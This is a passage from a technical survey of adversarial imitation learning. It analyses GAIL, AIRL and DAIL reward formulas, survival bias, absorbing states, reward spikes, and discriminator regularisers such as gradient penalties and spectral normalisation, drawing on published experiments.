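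The true divergence here was probably close to the maximum. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 m/s, while the trained policy's commands were exactly 1.0 m/s on 99.65% of steps, so a speed threshold would have separated the two almost perfectly. The researchers were concerned about this cue, but the discriminator's accuracy of 55–60% suggests that it made little use of speed. They also froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's samples passed 75%, which would help to keep the loss steady whether or not the policy was improving.

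The researchers trained only one GAIL policy and don't claim that the narrow range of logits caused its poor play. One run is enough to show that a stable loss curve can accompany a poor reward, but not how often this happens.

### Survival bias

Many tasks end an episode early, for instance when a robot falls over or reaches its goal. A constant reward does then influence the policy. If the reward is $c$ per step, an episode of $T$ steps has the return

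$$G = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

which grows with $T$ if $c$ is positive and falls with $T$ if $c$ is negative. A positive reward thus favours long episodes, and a negative one favours ending them quickly. This effect is called survival bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed that a policy can improve under a constant reward on Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls. They used an untrained discriminator that output $D = 0.5$ for every input, so the GAIL reward was always $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With no demonstrations and no reward learning, the policy reached a return of about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's and higher than behavioural cloning's. A respectable return on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

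Survival bias also undermines the link between these rewards and divergences. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* derives that link for episodes of equal length $T$, where the expected total reward is $T$ times the average reward per visit. If the length varies, the expected total is the average length times the average reward per visit, and the policy can raise the total by changing either factor.

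The AIRL reward can also have this bias, even though it takes both positive and negative values. With an ideal discriminator, its average over the policy's own visits equals the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so the average is never positive. Until the policy matches the expert, it can accumulate less negative reward by ending episodes sooner. This incentive is strongest early in training, when the divergence is largest. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that learners at this stage often end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

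*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas using PPO, five demonstrations and a gradient penalty on the discriminator. The table gives normalised returns for five of them, with the expert at about 1.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | Half-Cheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ (GAIL) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
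| $D^2$ | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| $e^D$ | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Logit (AIRL) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| $\log D$ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

The reward formula hardly matters on Half-Cheetah and Reacher, where episodes always have the same length. On the other four tasks, a fall ends the episode, and the AIRL reward and $\log D$ mostly fail. *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration* (2020) had earlier described a similar split on three tasks, with all the formulas it tested doing well on Half-Cheetah.

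Wang was surprised that the GAIL reward worked so well, given Kostrikov and colleagues' criticism of it. But the learner has no reason to finish an episode early in any of the six tasks, so the reward's bias either helped or made no difference.

The results for $e^D$ show, however, that a positive reward is not sufficient. This reward always lies between 1 and 2.7, so even behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's receives more than a third of the maximum. Wang suspects that this high minimum disrupts early learning. A survival bonus seems to help only if imitating the expert yields much more reward than surviving does.

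### Absorbing states

On tasks with a goal, the GAIL reward can give a policy a higher return for never finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states, where the expert goes from start to middle to goal and the episode ends. Suppose the policy already does the same, so that $D = ½$ and each step gives a reward of 0.69. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its return is 1.38. If it instead moves back and forth between start and middle forever, it receives 0.69 on every other step, even if the steps back give no reward. Its return is then 34.8, so the reward strongly favors looping over imitating the expert.

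The cause is an unstated assumption, common in reinforcement learning theory, that a finished episode continues forever in an "absorbing state" with zero reward. Zero is sensible when a designer has chosen the other rewards around it, but it can be far too low or too high compared with learned rewards.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn the absorbing state's reward as well:

1. Add one input to every state, set to 0 during the episode. The absorbing state has this input set to 1 and all the others set to 0.
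2. When an episode really ends, as opposed to reaching a time limit, add a transition into the absorbing state and one from that state to itself. Do this for both the expert's episodes and the policy's.
3. Train the discriminator and the critic on these transitions along with all the others.

The return from the last real step $T$ is now

$$r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r(s_{\text{abs}}).$$

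In the three-state example, the matching policy earns 0.69 per step forever, a return of 69.3. Going back once before finishing earns 68.6, and moving back and forth forever earns 34.8, so the best choice is now to imitate the expert. On tasks where the expert never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the policy's data, so its reward is low and the learner has an incentive to avoid it.

They also tried putting the formula for the return directly into the critic's targets. This was much less stable, probably because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the formula multiplies any error in the absorbing state's reward by 99. In the version they kept, the critic learns the value gradually from the added transitions.

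They tested the remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. With 600 human demonstrations, the plain GAIL reward failed completely, while their method learned quickly. The remedy also improved results with the AIRL reward on tasks where survival matters. Orsini and colleagues later found that the GAIL reward's large advantage on tasks with variable episode lengths disappeared once they added absorbing states.

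Some researchers avoid the problem by making all episodes the same length. Chirra and colleagues did this for their control tasks, but not for small arcade games, where fixed lengths made performance much worse.

### Reward formulas at extreme logits

Once the treatment of episode endings is decided, the reward formula still determines how much of the discriminator's ranking reaches the policy. The table compares four formulas as functions of the logit $\ell$.

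| Reward | Formula | Range | Slope | At $\ell=-5$ | At $\ell=0$ | At $\ell=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | Above 0 | $D$ | 0.007 | 0.69 | 5.01 |
| AIRL | $\ell$ | Unlimited | 1 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | Below 0 | $1-D$ | −5.01 | −0.69 | −0.007 |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | Up to 0.37 | $-(1+\ell)e^{\ell}$ | 0.034 | 0 | −742 |

The AIRL reward is the sum of the GAIL reward and $\log D$. Nearly all of its slope comes from $\log D$ when the logit is very negative, and from the GAIL reward when the logit is very positive.

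When the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's samples from the demonstrations, the AIRL reward and $\log D$ preserve its ranking of poor samples better than the GAIL reward does. But they do so with large negative values, which give the learner the strongest incentive to end episodes early in tasks with variable episode lengths. Absorbing states or fixed episode lengths remove this incentive, which may explain why Orsini and colleagues found the AIRL reward best for demonstrations from trained policies when absorbing states were used.

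With an ideal discriminator and episodes of equal length, a reward formula corresponds to a fixed objective if the reward always rises with the logit. The reward then falls as the policy visits a state-action pair more often, so the negative reward rises with $\rho_\pi(s,a)$. For each pair, a function with the negative reward as its slope is therefore convex, and summing these functions gives a convex objective whose gradient is the negative reward. When the policy matches the expert, all pairs have the same reward, so shifting visits between them cannot improve the objective.

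GAIL, AIRL and $\log D$ pass this test. FAIRL fails because its reward peaks at $\ell = -1$ and falls above that, so it gives lower rewards to more expert-like samples over the range where a good policy's samples lie. The penalty also becomes very large at very positive logits. Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL did much worse than the other three formulas, and that clipping large rewards helped it considerably.

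*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* originally reported far better results for FAIRL. With four demonstrations, FAIRL's return was 6,607 on Ant and 4,297 on Walker2d, compared with 6,024 and 3,979 for AIRL. This may be partly because FAIRL correctly ranks samples with $\ell < -1$, where many of a poor policy's samples lie. Its reward is also positive at every negative logit, so it could provide a survival bonus on both tasks. Neither effect explains how the policy would keep improving once it was close to the expert.

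That paper also plots $\log D$ under the name GAIL, and concludes that GAIL only discourages the policy from doing things more often than the expert. Chirra and colleagues use $-\log(1-D)$ and conclude that it only encourages things the policy does too rarely. Both descriptions are reasonable for their formulas, though neither reward is completely flat over the range where its description implies no effect.

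### Reward spikes

A learned reward can also suddenly become huge rather than flat. The GAIL and AIRL rewards both grow without limit as $D$ approaches 1. Each is about 6.9 at $D = 0.999$ and about 13.8 at $D = 0.999999$. This happens when the policy tries something that is common for the expert but very rare for the policy. A high reward is appropriate there, but an extreme one can dominate a batch and distort the critic's value estimates.

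Wang et al. studied spikes in their work on exploding gradients. They ran five algorithms 11 times each on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. Three of the algorithms train deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state apart from added exploration noise. More than 36% of the runs with deterministic policies failed, usually from the start. All the runs with stochastic policies succeeded, but they learned about ten times more slowly.

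Their theorem represents a deterministic policy as a Gaussian centred on $h(s)$ whose spread $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. For an expert action $a$, the gradient contains the factor $(a-h(s))/\sigma^2$. They conclude that the gradient explodes whenever $a$ differs from $h(s)$.

The argument does not account for the policy's probability density at the expert's action, which also appears in the formula and shrinks much faster than $1/\sigma^2$ grows. If the actions are 0.5 apart, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.05 makes $1/\sigma^2$ four times larger and the density about $10^{16}$ times smaller. In a problem with one state, the gradient in the theorem therefore vanishes. The experiments also use algorithms that the theorem does not describe, because they update the policy through a critic's gradient.

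The experiments provide better evidence that training fails when $D$ nears 1, but it isn't clear which samples $D$ was evaluated on. Wang et al. plot a probability that approaches 1 in the failed runs. Their text describes it as $D$ on the expert's demonstrations, which would mean that the discriminator could tell these from the policy's samples and that the policy's rewards were near zero. The caption describes it as $D$ on the policy's samples, which would mean that the rewards spiked.

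The proposed remedy, CREDO, clips the reward by replacing $r$ with $\min(r, c)$, where $c = 5$. With the GAIL reward, this affects only samples with $D$ above 0.993, where the expert's density is more than about 147 times the policy's. Adding clipping to one of the deterministic algorithms greatly reduced the number of failed runs, and learning remained about ten times faster than with PPO. Since clipping doesn't change rewards that are already near zero, this result suggests that reward spikes at least start the failures. An early spike might push the policy towards extreme actions, which the discriminator could then easily recognise.

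Wang et al. also argue that the AIRL reward is safer than the GAIL reward because it exceeds any given limit over a smaller range of $D$. The range is smaller, but at $c = 5$ the AIRL reward passes the limit at $D = 0.99331$ and the GAIL reward at $D = 0.99326$, a difference too small to explain much. If the AIRL reward does make deterministic policies more stable, the reason probably lies at lower values of $D$, where the two formulas differ more.

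### Searching for a better formula

Chirra and colleagues searched through 200 candidate formulas, starting with GAIL, AIRL, FAIRL and $\log D$, each written as short code. In every round, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of formulas with their scores and combined or modified them to write new ones. The researchers trained a policy with each candidate and measured the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. They kept the candidates with the smallest distances for the next round.

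The search took three hours and used only a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders from the MinAtar collection. They call the winning formula, $\tfrac12\sigma(\ell)(1+\tanh\ell)$, DAIL (discovered adversarial imitation learning). Since $\tfrac12(1+\tanh\ell) = \sigma(2\ell)$, it simplifies to

$$r = \sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(2\ell).$$

This is close to $\sigma(\ell)^2 = D^2$, one of the formulas Wang had tried. It passes the test for a fixed objective, because both factors rise with the logit. Chirra and colleagues state that DAIL does not correspond to a valid f-divergence (the family that includes the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences) and so has no theoretical guarantee. But their own general formula for rewards gives one. Let $u = \rho_\pi/\rho_E$ and

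$$f'(u) = -\frac{1}{(1+u)(1+u^2)}.$$

This slope increases with $u$, so $f$ is convex, and DAIL's reward is the negative of the slope. DAIL is therefore as well founded as GAIL when the discriminator is ideal, policy steps are small and episodes have equal length.

On the game used for the search, DAIL's Wasserstein distance was 20% lower than GAIL's and its return was 12.5% higher. Those figures probably overstate its advantage somewhat, because the search selected the formula for that game, so results elsewhere matter more. On two other MinAtar games, DAIL clearly beat all four starting formulas. On five simulated control tasks, its mean return was significantly higher than theirs, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. It also beat GAIL on Space Invaders when the researchers replaced PPO with another learning algorithm. A second search on Space Invaders produced formulas of a similar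 shape, and a search on Breakout ranked DAIL itself among the top five.

To explain the gains, Chirra and colleagues looked at the logits during training. Most of the policy's samples had logits between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they associate with nearly random behaviour. DAIL's reward is close to zero in that tail, but GAIL's is still noticeably positive, so they argue that GAIL rewards poor behaviour and gives a noisier signal.

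They tested this by using each of DAIL's two factors alone as the reward. The table gives the reward for near-random behaviour ($\ell=-2$) and for a perfect match ($\ell=0$).

| Reward | At $\ell=-2$ | At $\ell=0$ | Share of the match's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.127 | 0.693 | 18% |
| $\sigma(\ell)$ | 0.119 | 0.5 | 24% |
| $\sigma(2\ell)$ | 0.018 | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| DAIL, $\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(2\ell)$ | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.9% |

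On Space Invaders, DAIL did best, $\sigma(2\ell)$ came next and $\sigma(\ell)$ was worst, which is the order their explanation predicts.

Survival bias would produce the same order, though. The MinAtar episodes vary in length, so a learner can collect reward by surviving without playing well. About five and a half steps of near-random play earn as much as one step of perfect imitation under the GAIL reward, compared with more than 100 under the DAIL reward. When episodes are all the same length, a positive reward for poor behaviour does no harm by itself, because only the differences between rewards matter. DAIL's advantage was clearest on the games and more mixed on the control tasks, where episode length was fixed. This suggests that weaker survival bias accounts for at least part of the gain. Comparing DAIL and GAIL on the games with absorbing states added would show how much.

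DAIL's reward is also risky because it is nearly flat at very negative logits. At $\ell = -5$ it is about 0.0000003, so if the discriminator confidently identifies the policy's samples, DAIL's rewards become too similar to rank those samples even sooner than GAIL's do. The formula suits logits that stay above about −2, and the main experiments used a gradient penalty that limits how sharply the discriminator can separate the policy's samples from the expert's. Without any such regularisation, GAIL scored slightly higher than DAIL on the MinAtar games.

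## Gradient penalties and other limits on the discriminator

The gradient penalty in Chirra and colleagues' main experiments is one of several techniques that stop a discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs. A smoother discriminator is worse at separating expert samples from the policy's samples, but it can give a poor policy more guidance on how to improve. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial imitation needs this smoothness or only benefits from it.

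### A limit on slope

A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

For a smooth function of one variable, the smallest such $L$ is the steepest slope on the curve. The line $3x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 3, while $x^2$ has none, because it gets steeper without limit.

Suppose a discriminator $D(x)=\sigma(cx)$ has a single input $x$, such as a robot's speed relative to some reference. Its steepest slope is $c/4$, at $x=0$. The expert's samples are all at $x=0.1$ and the policy's are all at $x=-0.1$. The table compares a steep discriminator ($c=50$) with a gentle one ($c=4$).

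| $x$ | $D$, steep ($L=12.5$) | GAIL reward | $D$, gentle ($L=1$) | GAIL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| −0.1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 5.01 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The steep discriminator is almost always right, but under it a policy that improves from −0.2 to −0.1 gains only 0.007 in reward. The same improvement gains 0.14 under the gentle discriminator. The gentle discriminator must be much less confident, because with $L=1$ the values of $D$ for two samples 0.2 apart can differ by at most 0.2.

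The effect of a limit on the discriminator's slope depends on the units of the input. If speed is in centimetres per second instead of metres per second, the slope with respect to speed is 100 times smaller, and a limit of 1 becomes far less strict. This may explain why Orsini and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the best regulariser in some environments, notably Ant, depended strongly on whether and how they rescaled the observations.

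### Strength, target and placement

The gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\zeta}\big[(\|\nabla_x D(x)\|-k)^2\big].$$

Here $x$ is a state-action pair, $\lambda$ is the penalty strength, $k$ is the target slope (unrelated to the pull $k$ in the two-action model), and $\zeta$ is the distribution of points where the penalty applies. The technique comes from Wasserstein generative adversarial networks, whose theory requires a Lipschitz constant of 1. Imitation researchers mostly kept the ordinary classifier and borrowed only the penalty.

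Strength and target interact, as a simple case shows. Let $D$ be a straight line between one expert sample and one policy sample a distance $d$ apart, and let $w$ be the difference between its two values. If they lie symmetrically around ½, the loss is

$$-2\log\frac{1+w}{2}+\lambda\Big(\frac{w}{d}-k\Big)^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $w/d - k = d/(\lambda(1+w))$. For $d=0.2$, the solutions are as follows.

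| Strength $\lambda$ | Difference in $D$, target 0 | Difference in $D$, target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.20 |

With a target slope of 0, a strong penalty removes nearly all of the difference between the samples. With a target of 1, it only holds the slope close to 1. Blondé and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested combinations of penalty strength $\lambda$ and target $k$. A target of 0 gave poor results unless $\lambda$ was very small, while a target of 1 did worse when $\lambda$ was small. They settled on $k=1$ and $\lambda=10$.

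Once the policy matches the expert, the ideal discriminator is flat at ½, but a target of 1 gives a flat discriminator a penalty of $\lambda$, which is 10 at their setting, compared with a classification loss of about 1.39. The penalty therefore pushes the discriminator to keep a slope even when policy and expert no longer differ. A target of 0 avoids this and acts much like the pull towards ½, which raised the two-action model's stability limit by a factor of $1+k/4$ and weakened the reward by the same factor. A one-sided penalty, which applies only when the slope exceeds the target, also avoids the problem. Blondé and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the two-sided version, so the benefit of a target of 1 seems to come from limiting steep slopes.

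The penalty acts only at the points where the algorithm evaluates it. The original version picks an expert sample and a policy sample and penalises the discriminator's slope at a random point on the line between them. The DRAGAN variant adds noise to expert samples instead, and Blondé and colleagues also tried adding noise to policy samples. All three beat no penalty in almost every environment. On the four harder tasks, using points between expert and policy samples gave the highest returns and the steadiest curves, while the curves for the other two options became jittery late in training on Walker2d and Half-Cheetah.

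Their explanation is that smoothing the region between policy and expert creates a path of gradually rising rewards. As the policy improves, the lines between them get shorter and the penalty concentrates where the policy needs to go next. This is plausible, but the noise was very large. Its variance of 10 in every input moves a typical point about 12 units in Hopper's 14 input dimensions, while the observations stay between −5 and 5. Most of the penalised points were therefore far from any real sample. The comparison shows that smoothing remote regions is less useful, but it does not fairly test smoothing the reward close to expert samples.

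### Limits built into the network

Spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope without requiring a choice of points at which to penalise it. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by this value. If the activation functions between the layers have slopes of at most 1, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

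That output is the logit, however, and the slopes of $D$ and the logit $\ell$ differ:

$$\|\nabla D\| = D(1-D)\,\|\nabla \ell\|.$$

Since $D(1-D)$ is at most ¼, limiting the logit's slope to 1 limits the slope of $D$ to ¼. The values of $D$ for two samples 0.2 apart could then differ by at most about 0.05, as with 0.475 and 0.525. Spectral normalisation is therefore at least four times as strict as a limit of 1 on the slope of $D$. In practice it is usually stricter, because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction by the maximum amount.

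The same conversion matters for gradient penalties. Blondé and colleagues penalise the slope of $D$, while Orsini and colleagues penalise the slope of the logit, so the same $\lambda$ or $k$ sets a different penalty in each paper.

Dropout and weight decay are standard regularisers from supervised learning that limit the slope only indirectly, without setting a particular maximum. Dropout switches off a random share of the inputs or hidden units at each training step, so the network cannot rely heavily on any one of them. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step, and a network with small weights cannot have a steep output.

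### From a sharp reward to a sharp critic

The strongest argument for limiting the discriminator's slope concerns methods that learn from a replay buffer. Blondé and colleagues argue that an overfitted discriminator creates narrow peaks in the reward at the expert's samples. The critic then learns its own peaks, and a deterministic policy overfits to them because it follows the critic's slope with respect to the action. They call this an overfitting cascade.

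A critic that learns from its own predictions is especially vulnerable to peaks in the learned reward. A one-step Bellman target passes on a single peak at nearly full size, whereas averaging the rewards over a whole episode dilutes it. Targets that add up the rewards from several steps before using the critic's prediction fall in between, and Blondé and colleagues used them for this reason.

They also proved a theorem that bounds the critic's slope in terms of the reward's slope. Assume that the environment and the policy are deterministic and that the reward has Lipschitz constant $\delta$. Let $A$ be the most the next state can change per unit change in the current state-action pair, and $B$ the most the policy's action can change per unit change in the state.

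Shift a state-action pair by a small amount $\epsilon$. The next state shifts by at most $A\epsilon$ and the next action by at most $AB\epsilon$, so the next pair shifts by at most $M\epsilon$, where $M = A\sqrt{1+B^2}$. After $j$ steps the shift is at most $M^j\epsilon$, and the reward at that step changes by at most $\delta M^j\epsilon$. Adding up the discounted changes gives

$$\|\nabla Q\| \;\le\; \delta\sum_{j\ge 0}(\gamma M)^j \;=\; \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma M} \qquad\text{if } \gamma M<1.$$

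The published bound on the critic's slope, $\delta/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2C}$ with $C=A^2\max(1,B^2)$, is too small because the proof relies on the false assumption that the squared norm of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their squared norms. A counterexample is an environment whose state never changes, with the reward $r=\delta s$ and a policy that ignores the state. With $\gamma=0.99$, the critic's slope is $100\delta$, but the published bound is only about $7\delta$. The main conclusion, that halving the reward's slope halves the bound on the critic's slope, still holds after the error is corrected.

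Blondé and colleagues call the growth of small differences at each step "compounding variations" and compare it with the compounding errors of behavioural cloning. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 steps remaining, the corrected bound is about $9\delta$ for $M=0.9$, $63\delta$ for $M=1$ and $57{,}000\delta$ for $M=1.1$.

The theorem is less informative about real robots than a reader might conclude from these numbers. Its published version measures $A$ with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. Even a Hopper that never moved would have $A=\sqrt{11}\approx3.3$, because it has 11 state variables, and the condition for the infinite-horizon bound would fail. Measuring $A$ by the largest stretch in any direction would reduce it to 1, but with $\gamma=0.99$ the condition would still fail for any policy with $B$ above about 0.14. A bound for a fixed number of steps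 always exists but may be too large to be informative.

An upper bound also can't show that a steep reward does harm. A simpler and stronger reason to think it does is that the critic's value includes the immediate reward, so a spike in the reward also appears in the critic unless the later value cancels it.

The reward can be steeper than the discriminator. The slope of the GAIL reward is $\|\nabla D\|/(1-D)$, so if $D$ has a slope of at most 1, the reward's slope can reach 2 at $D=0.5$ and 10 at $D=0.9$. The slope of $\log D$ is $\|\nabla D\|/D$, which can be extremely large when $D$ is near 0, as it often is early in training. Blondé and colleagues suggest that this is why rewards containing $\log D$ did badly in their tests. The difference in performance was smaller on Half-Cheetah, the only task where the robot could not end an episode early, so survival bias may also have contributed.

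### The experiments behind "necessary"

Blondé and colleagues conclude that a Lipschitz reward is a "*sine qua non*" for good performance in off-policy adversarial imitation. Their base method combines a replay buffer, a deterministic policy and the GAIL reward. They gave it 10 demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each and ran every variant with five random seeds for 12 or 48 hours. The experts' average returns ranged from 4,112 on Hopper to 9,340 on a double pendulum, the easiest task.

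With a gradient penalty, the policy came close to the expert, but without one it earned almost no return on any task except the double pendulum. Spectral normalisation alone helped only slightly. Combining it with label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the policy still fell far short of the expert. Adding label smoothing to the gradient penalty made almost no difference. Xu and Denil's loss, which treats the policy's samples as unlabelled, failed to produce an expert-like policy on any task. On Hopper, the policy's return levelled off at about 1,000, a quarter of the expert's.

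With ordinary GAIL, which has no replay buffer, policies instead reached their best performance even without the penalty, and did so sooner without it on Ant and Half-Cheetah. The penalty still sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d and helped most on Humanoid. This fits the paper's account of the critic, since the off-policy method, unlike ordinary GAIL, trains the critic on its own predictions.

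They then checked whether the discriminator's slope really stayed below the target. For each action the policy chose during evaluation, they computed

$$\exp\big(-\max(0,\|\nabla D\|-k)^2\big),$$

which is 1 when the slope is within the limit. With $k=1$, it falls to 0.37 at a slope of 2 and 0.02 at a slope of 3. The score stayed near 0 without a penalty and near 1 with the penalty on points between the samples. The two noise-based versions scored between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the task. In a separate comparison of strengths from 0.001 to 10, a larger $\lambda$ always gave a higher score, and at $\lambda=10$ the score was 1 throughout.

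Higher scores went with higher returns in both comparisons, which is evidence that smoothness matters. But the score measures only the absence of steep slopes. A discriminator that gave every input the same value would score a perfect 1 and give the policy nothing to learn from. The comparison also stopped at $\lambda=10$, so it shows the harm from too weak a penalty but not how much harm a stronger one would do.

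The results for spectral normalisation are hard to reconcile with their broader claim that a Lipschitz reward is sufficient as well as necessary. A discriminator with spectral normalisation meets the Lipschitz limit everywhere, yet the policies trained with it did badly. Perhaps the limit was too strict and left the reward too flat. If so, an upper limit on the reward's slope isn't enough, because the slope also has to be steep enough.

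### Half a million trained policies

Orsini and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a much broader study. They trained over 500,000 policies using a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven discriminator regularisers. Five of their ten tasks were the simulated movement tasks Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. In the other five, a five-fingered robot hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. The door and hammer tasks each came in two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained policy and the other with demonstrations from a person.

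Each configuration used randomly chosen settings. A first round of about 120,000 policies eliminated clearly bad options, and a second round of about 250,000 produced most of the findings. The score for an option such as dropout was the 95th percentile of performance, averaged over the course of training, among all runs that used it. This is roughly the performance to expect from the best of 13 random configurations. The method can therefore assess each regulariser with settings that suit it, which a comparison with everything else fixed does not do.

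The table lists the regularisers and the settings that worked best.

| Regulariser | What it does | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Limits how far each layer stretches its input | Limit of 1 (only value tested) |
| Gradient penalty | Pushes the logit's slope towards a target | $\lambda=1$; target 1 slightly better on most tasks |
| Dropout | Switches off random inputs and hidden units | 50% of inputs, 75% of hidden units |
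| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights | Strength 10 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of expert and policy samples | Uniformly random blends |
| Positive-unlabelled loss | Treats policy samples as a mixture of good and bad | 70% good |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards uncertain classifications | Weight of about 0.03 |

Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were close behind and about equal. How well dropout and weight decay did surprised the researchers, who had not seen either used in adversarial imitation before.

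They then retrained with the best value found for each setting, using 30 seeds per regulariser. These runs used soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, with the AIRL reward. On Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, policies learned very well with no explicit regulariser, and adding one made little or no difference. Blondé and colleagues had found the gradient penalty indispensable on the same four tasks. Regularisation mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where several regularisers usually did about equally well.

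The discriminator's learning rate was critical for runs without a regulariser. They did best at $10^{-6}$, about 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the reinforcement learning algorithm. The positive-unlabelled loss and the entropy bonus, which change only the loss, also needed this very low rate. The other regularisers were much less sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate. Tests without a regulariser at an ordinary learning rate may therefore show a failure that a lower rate would avoid.

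Demonstrations from people needed more regularisation than those from trained policies, and worked better with smaller discriminator networks, lower learning rates and a discriminator that ignored the actions. People could pause, and they could end an episode when they judged the task complete, whereas the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps. An unrestrained discriminator can exploit such differences. On both human tasks the positive-unlabelled loss beat spectral normalisation, even though it had failed in every test by Blondé and colleagues. A gradient penalty with a target of 0 worked much better than one with a target of 1 for learning to hammer from human demonstrations.

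The best runs scored 3.7 on the door task and 5.6 on the hammer task, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the human demonstrator scores 1. Policies that score this far above the demonstrator are clearly good at the task, but they don't necessarily imitate the demonstrator closely.

The study also found that a discriminator with a single hidden layer gave the best results on every task. A large replay buffer of past policy samples worked better than a small one, and training the discriminator on twice as many batches helped slightly on the hand tasks. Building the policy's action probability into the discriminator, as AIRL does, hurt performance, mainly with soft actor-critic. Training the policy on expert transitions as well as its own brought very small gains, but on Humanoid even one expert transition per 256 of the policy's own did significant harm. Orsini and colleagues suspect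 that an overfitted discriminator rewards expert transitions too highly, the kind of peak that worried Blondé and colleagues.

### What remains of the word "necessary"

Blondé and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that the regularisers that rival the gradient penalty also limit the discriminator's slope, though less directly. Weight decay keeps the weights small, dropout makes the network respond similarly to slightly different inputs, and mixup trains its output to change gradually between expert and policy samples. On this view, the large study confirms that smoothness matters.

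For weight decay, a rough calculation supports them. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by at most about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, while decay of strength 10 shrinks a weight $v$ by $10\eta v$. The two balance at $v=0.1$, so weights cannot stay much above that size. In the best configuration the discriminator had one hidden layer of 64 units, and on Hopper it had 14 inputs. With no weight above 0.1, the logit's Lipschitz constant is at most

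$$0.1\sqrt{14\times 64}\;\times\;0.1\sqrt{64}\;\approx\;2.4.$$

This is a tight limit. The argument that dropout also limits the discriminator is weaker. Blondé and colleagues cite a result that dropout at rate $r$ multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by $1-r$, but many software libraries scale up the remaining units, which cancels this factor. The weights can also grow during training and offset any reduction.

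Even in the runs with no regulariser, the low learning rate limited how fast the discriminator could change. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, Adam needs about 100,000 steps to move a weight by 0.1, and the first layer's initial weights on Hopper had a typical size of about 0.27. The discriminator therefore stayed close to its smooth random initialisation for a long time. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such a low rate acts as a regulariser.

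The reply makes the claim defensible but much weaker. Any network with finite weights and ordinary activation functions has some Lipschitz constant, so requiring the reward to be Lipschitz rules out very little without a numerical bound on that constant. The gradient penalty is clearly not necessary, since other methods matched or beat it. The remaining claim is that off-policy adversarial imitation needs something to restrain the discriminator, whether a penalty, a constraint on the weights or slow training. Measuring the discriminator's slope in successful runs without a regulariser would directly test whether smoothness is the common factor.

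### What a strong limit costs

A limit on the discriminator's slope applies to all differences between inputs, including the ones that matter for the task. Suppose two ways of gripping an object are only 0.02 apart in the discriminator's inputs, but the expert always uses one and the other always drops the object. An ideal discriminator would separate them completely. But if $D$ is near ½ and its slope is at most 1, the GAIL rewards for the two grips can differ by only about 0.04.

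The limit also makes the discriminator rely more on differences that are large in the input's units. If the expert's and the policy's samples differ greatly in some irrelevant way, such as the colour of a gripper, the discriminator can separate them even with a gentle slope. A small but important difference in movement then contributes little to the reward.

Evidence of too much regularisation comes mostly from returns. Orsini and colleagues tested penalty strengths of 0.1, 1 and 10 on the logit's slope, and 1 did best overall. Blondé and colleagues penalised the slope of $D$ instead, and found that a target of 0 prevented learning at all but very small strengths. This is puzzling because Orsini and colleagues used the same target successfully with a penalty that was nominally no weaker. At $D=½$, a strength of 10 on the slope of $D$ equals only about 0.6 on the slope of the logit. Other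 differences between the two systems, such as the reward formula or the scaling of the inputs, must account for the disagreement.

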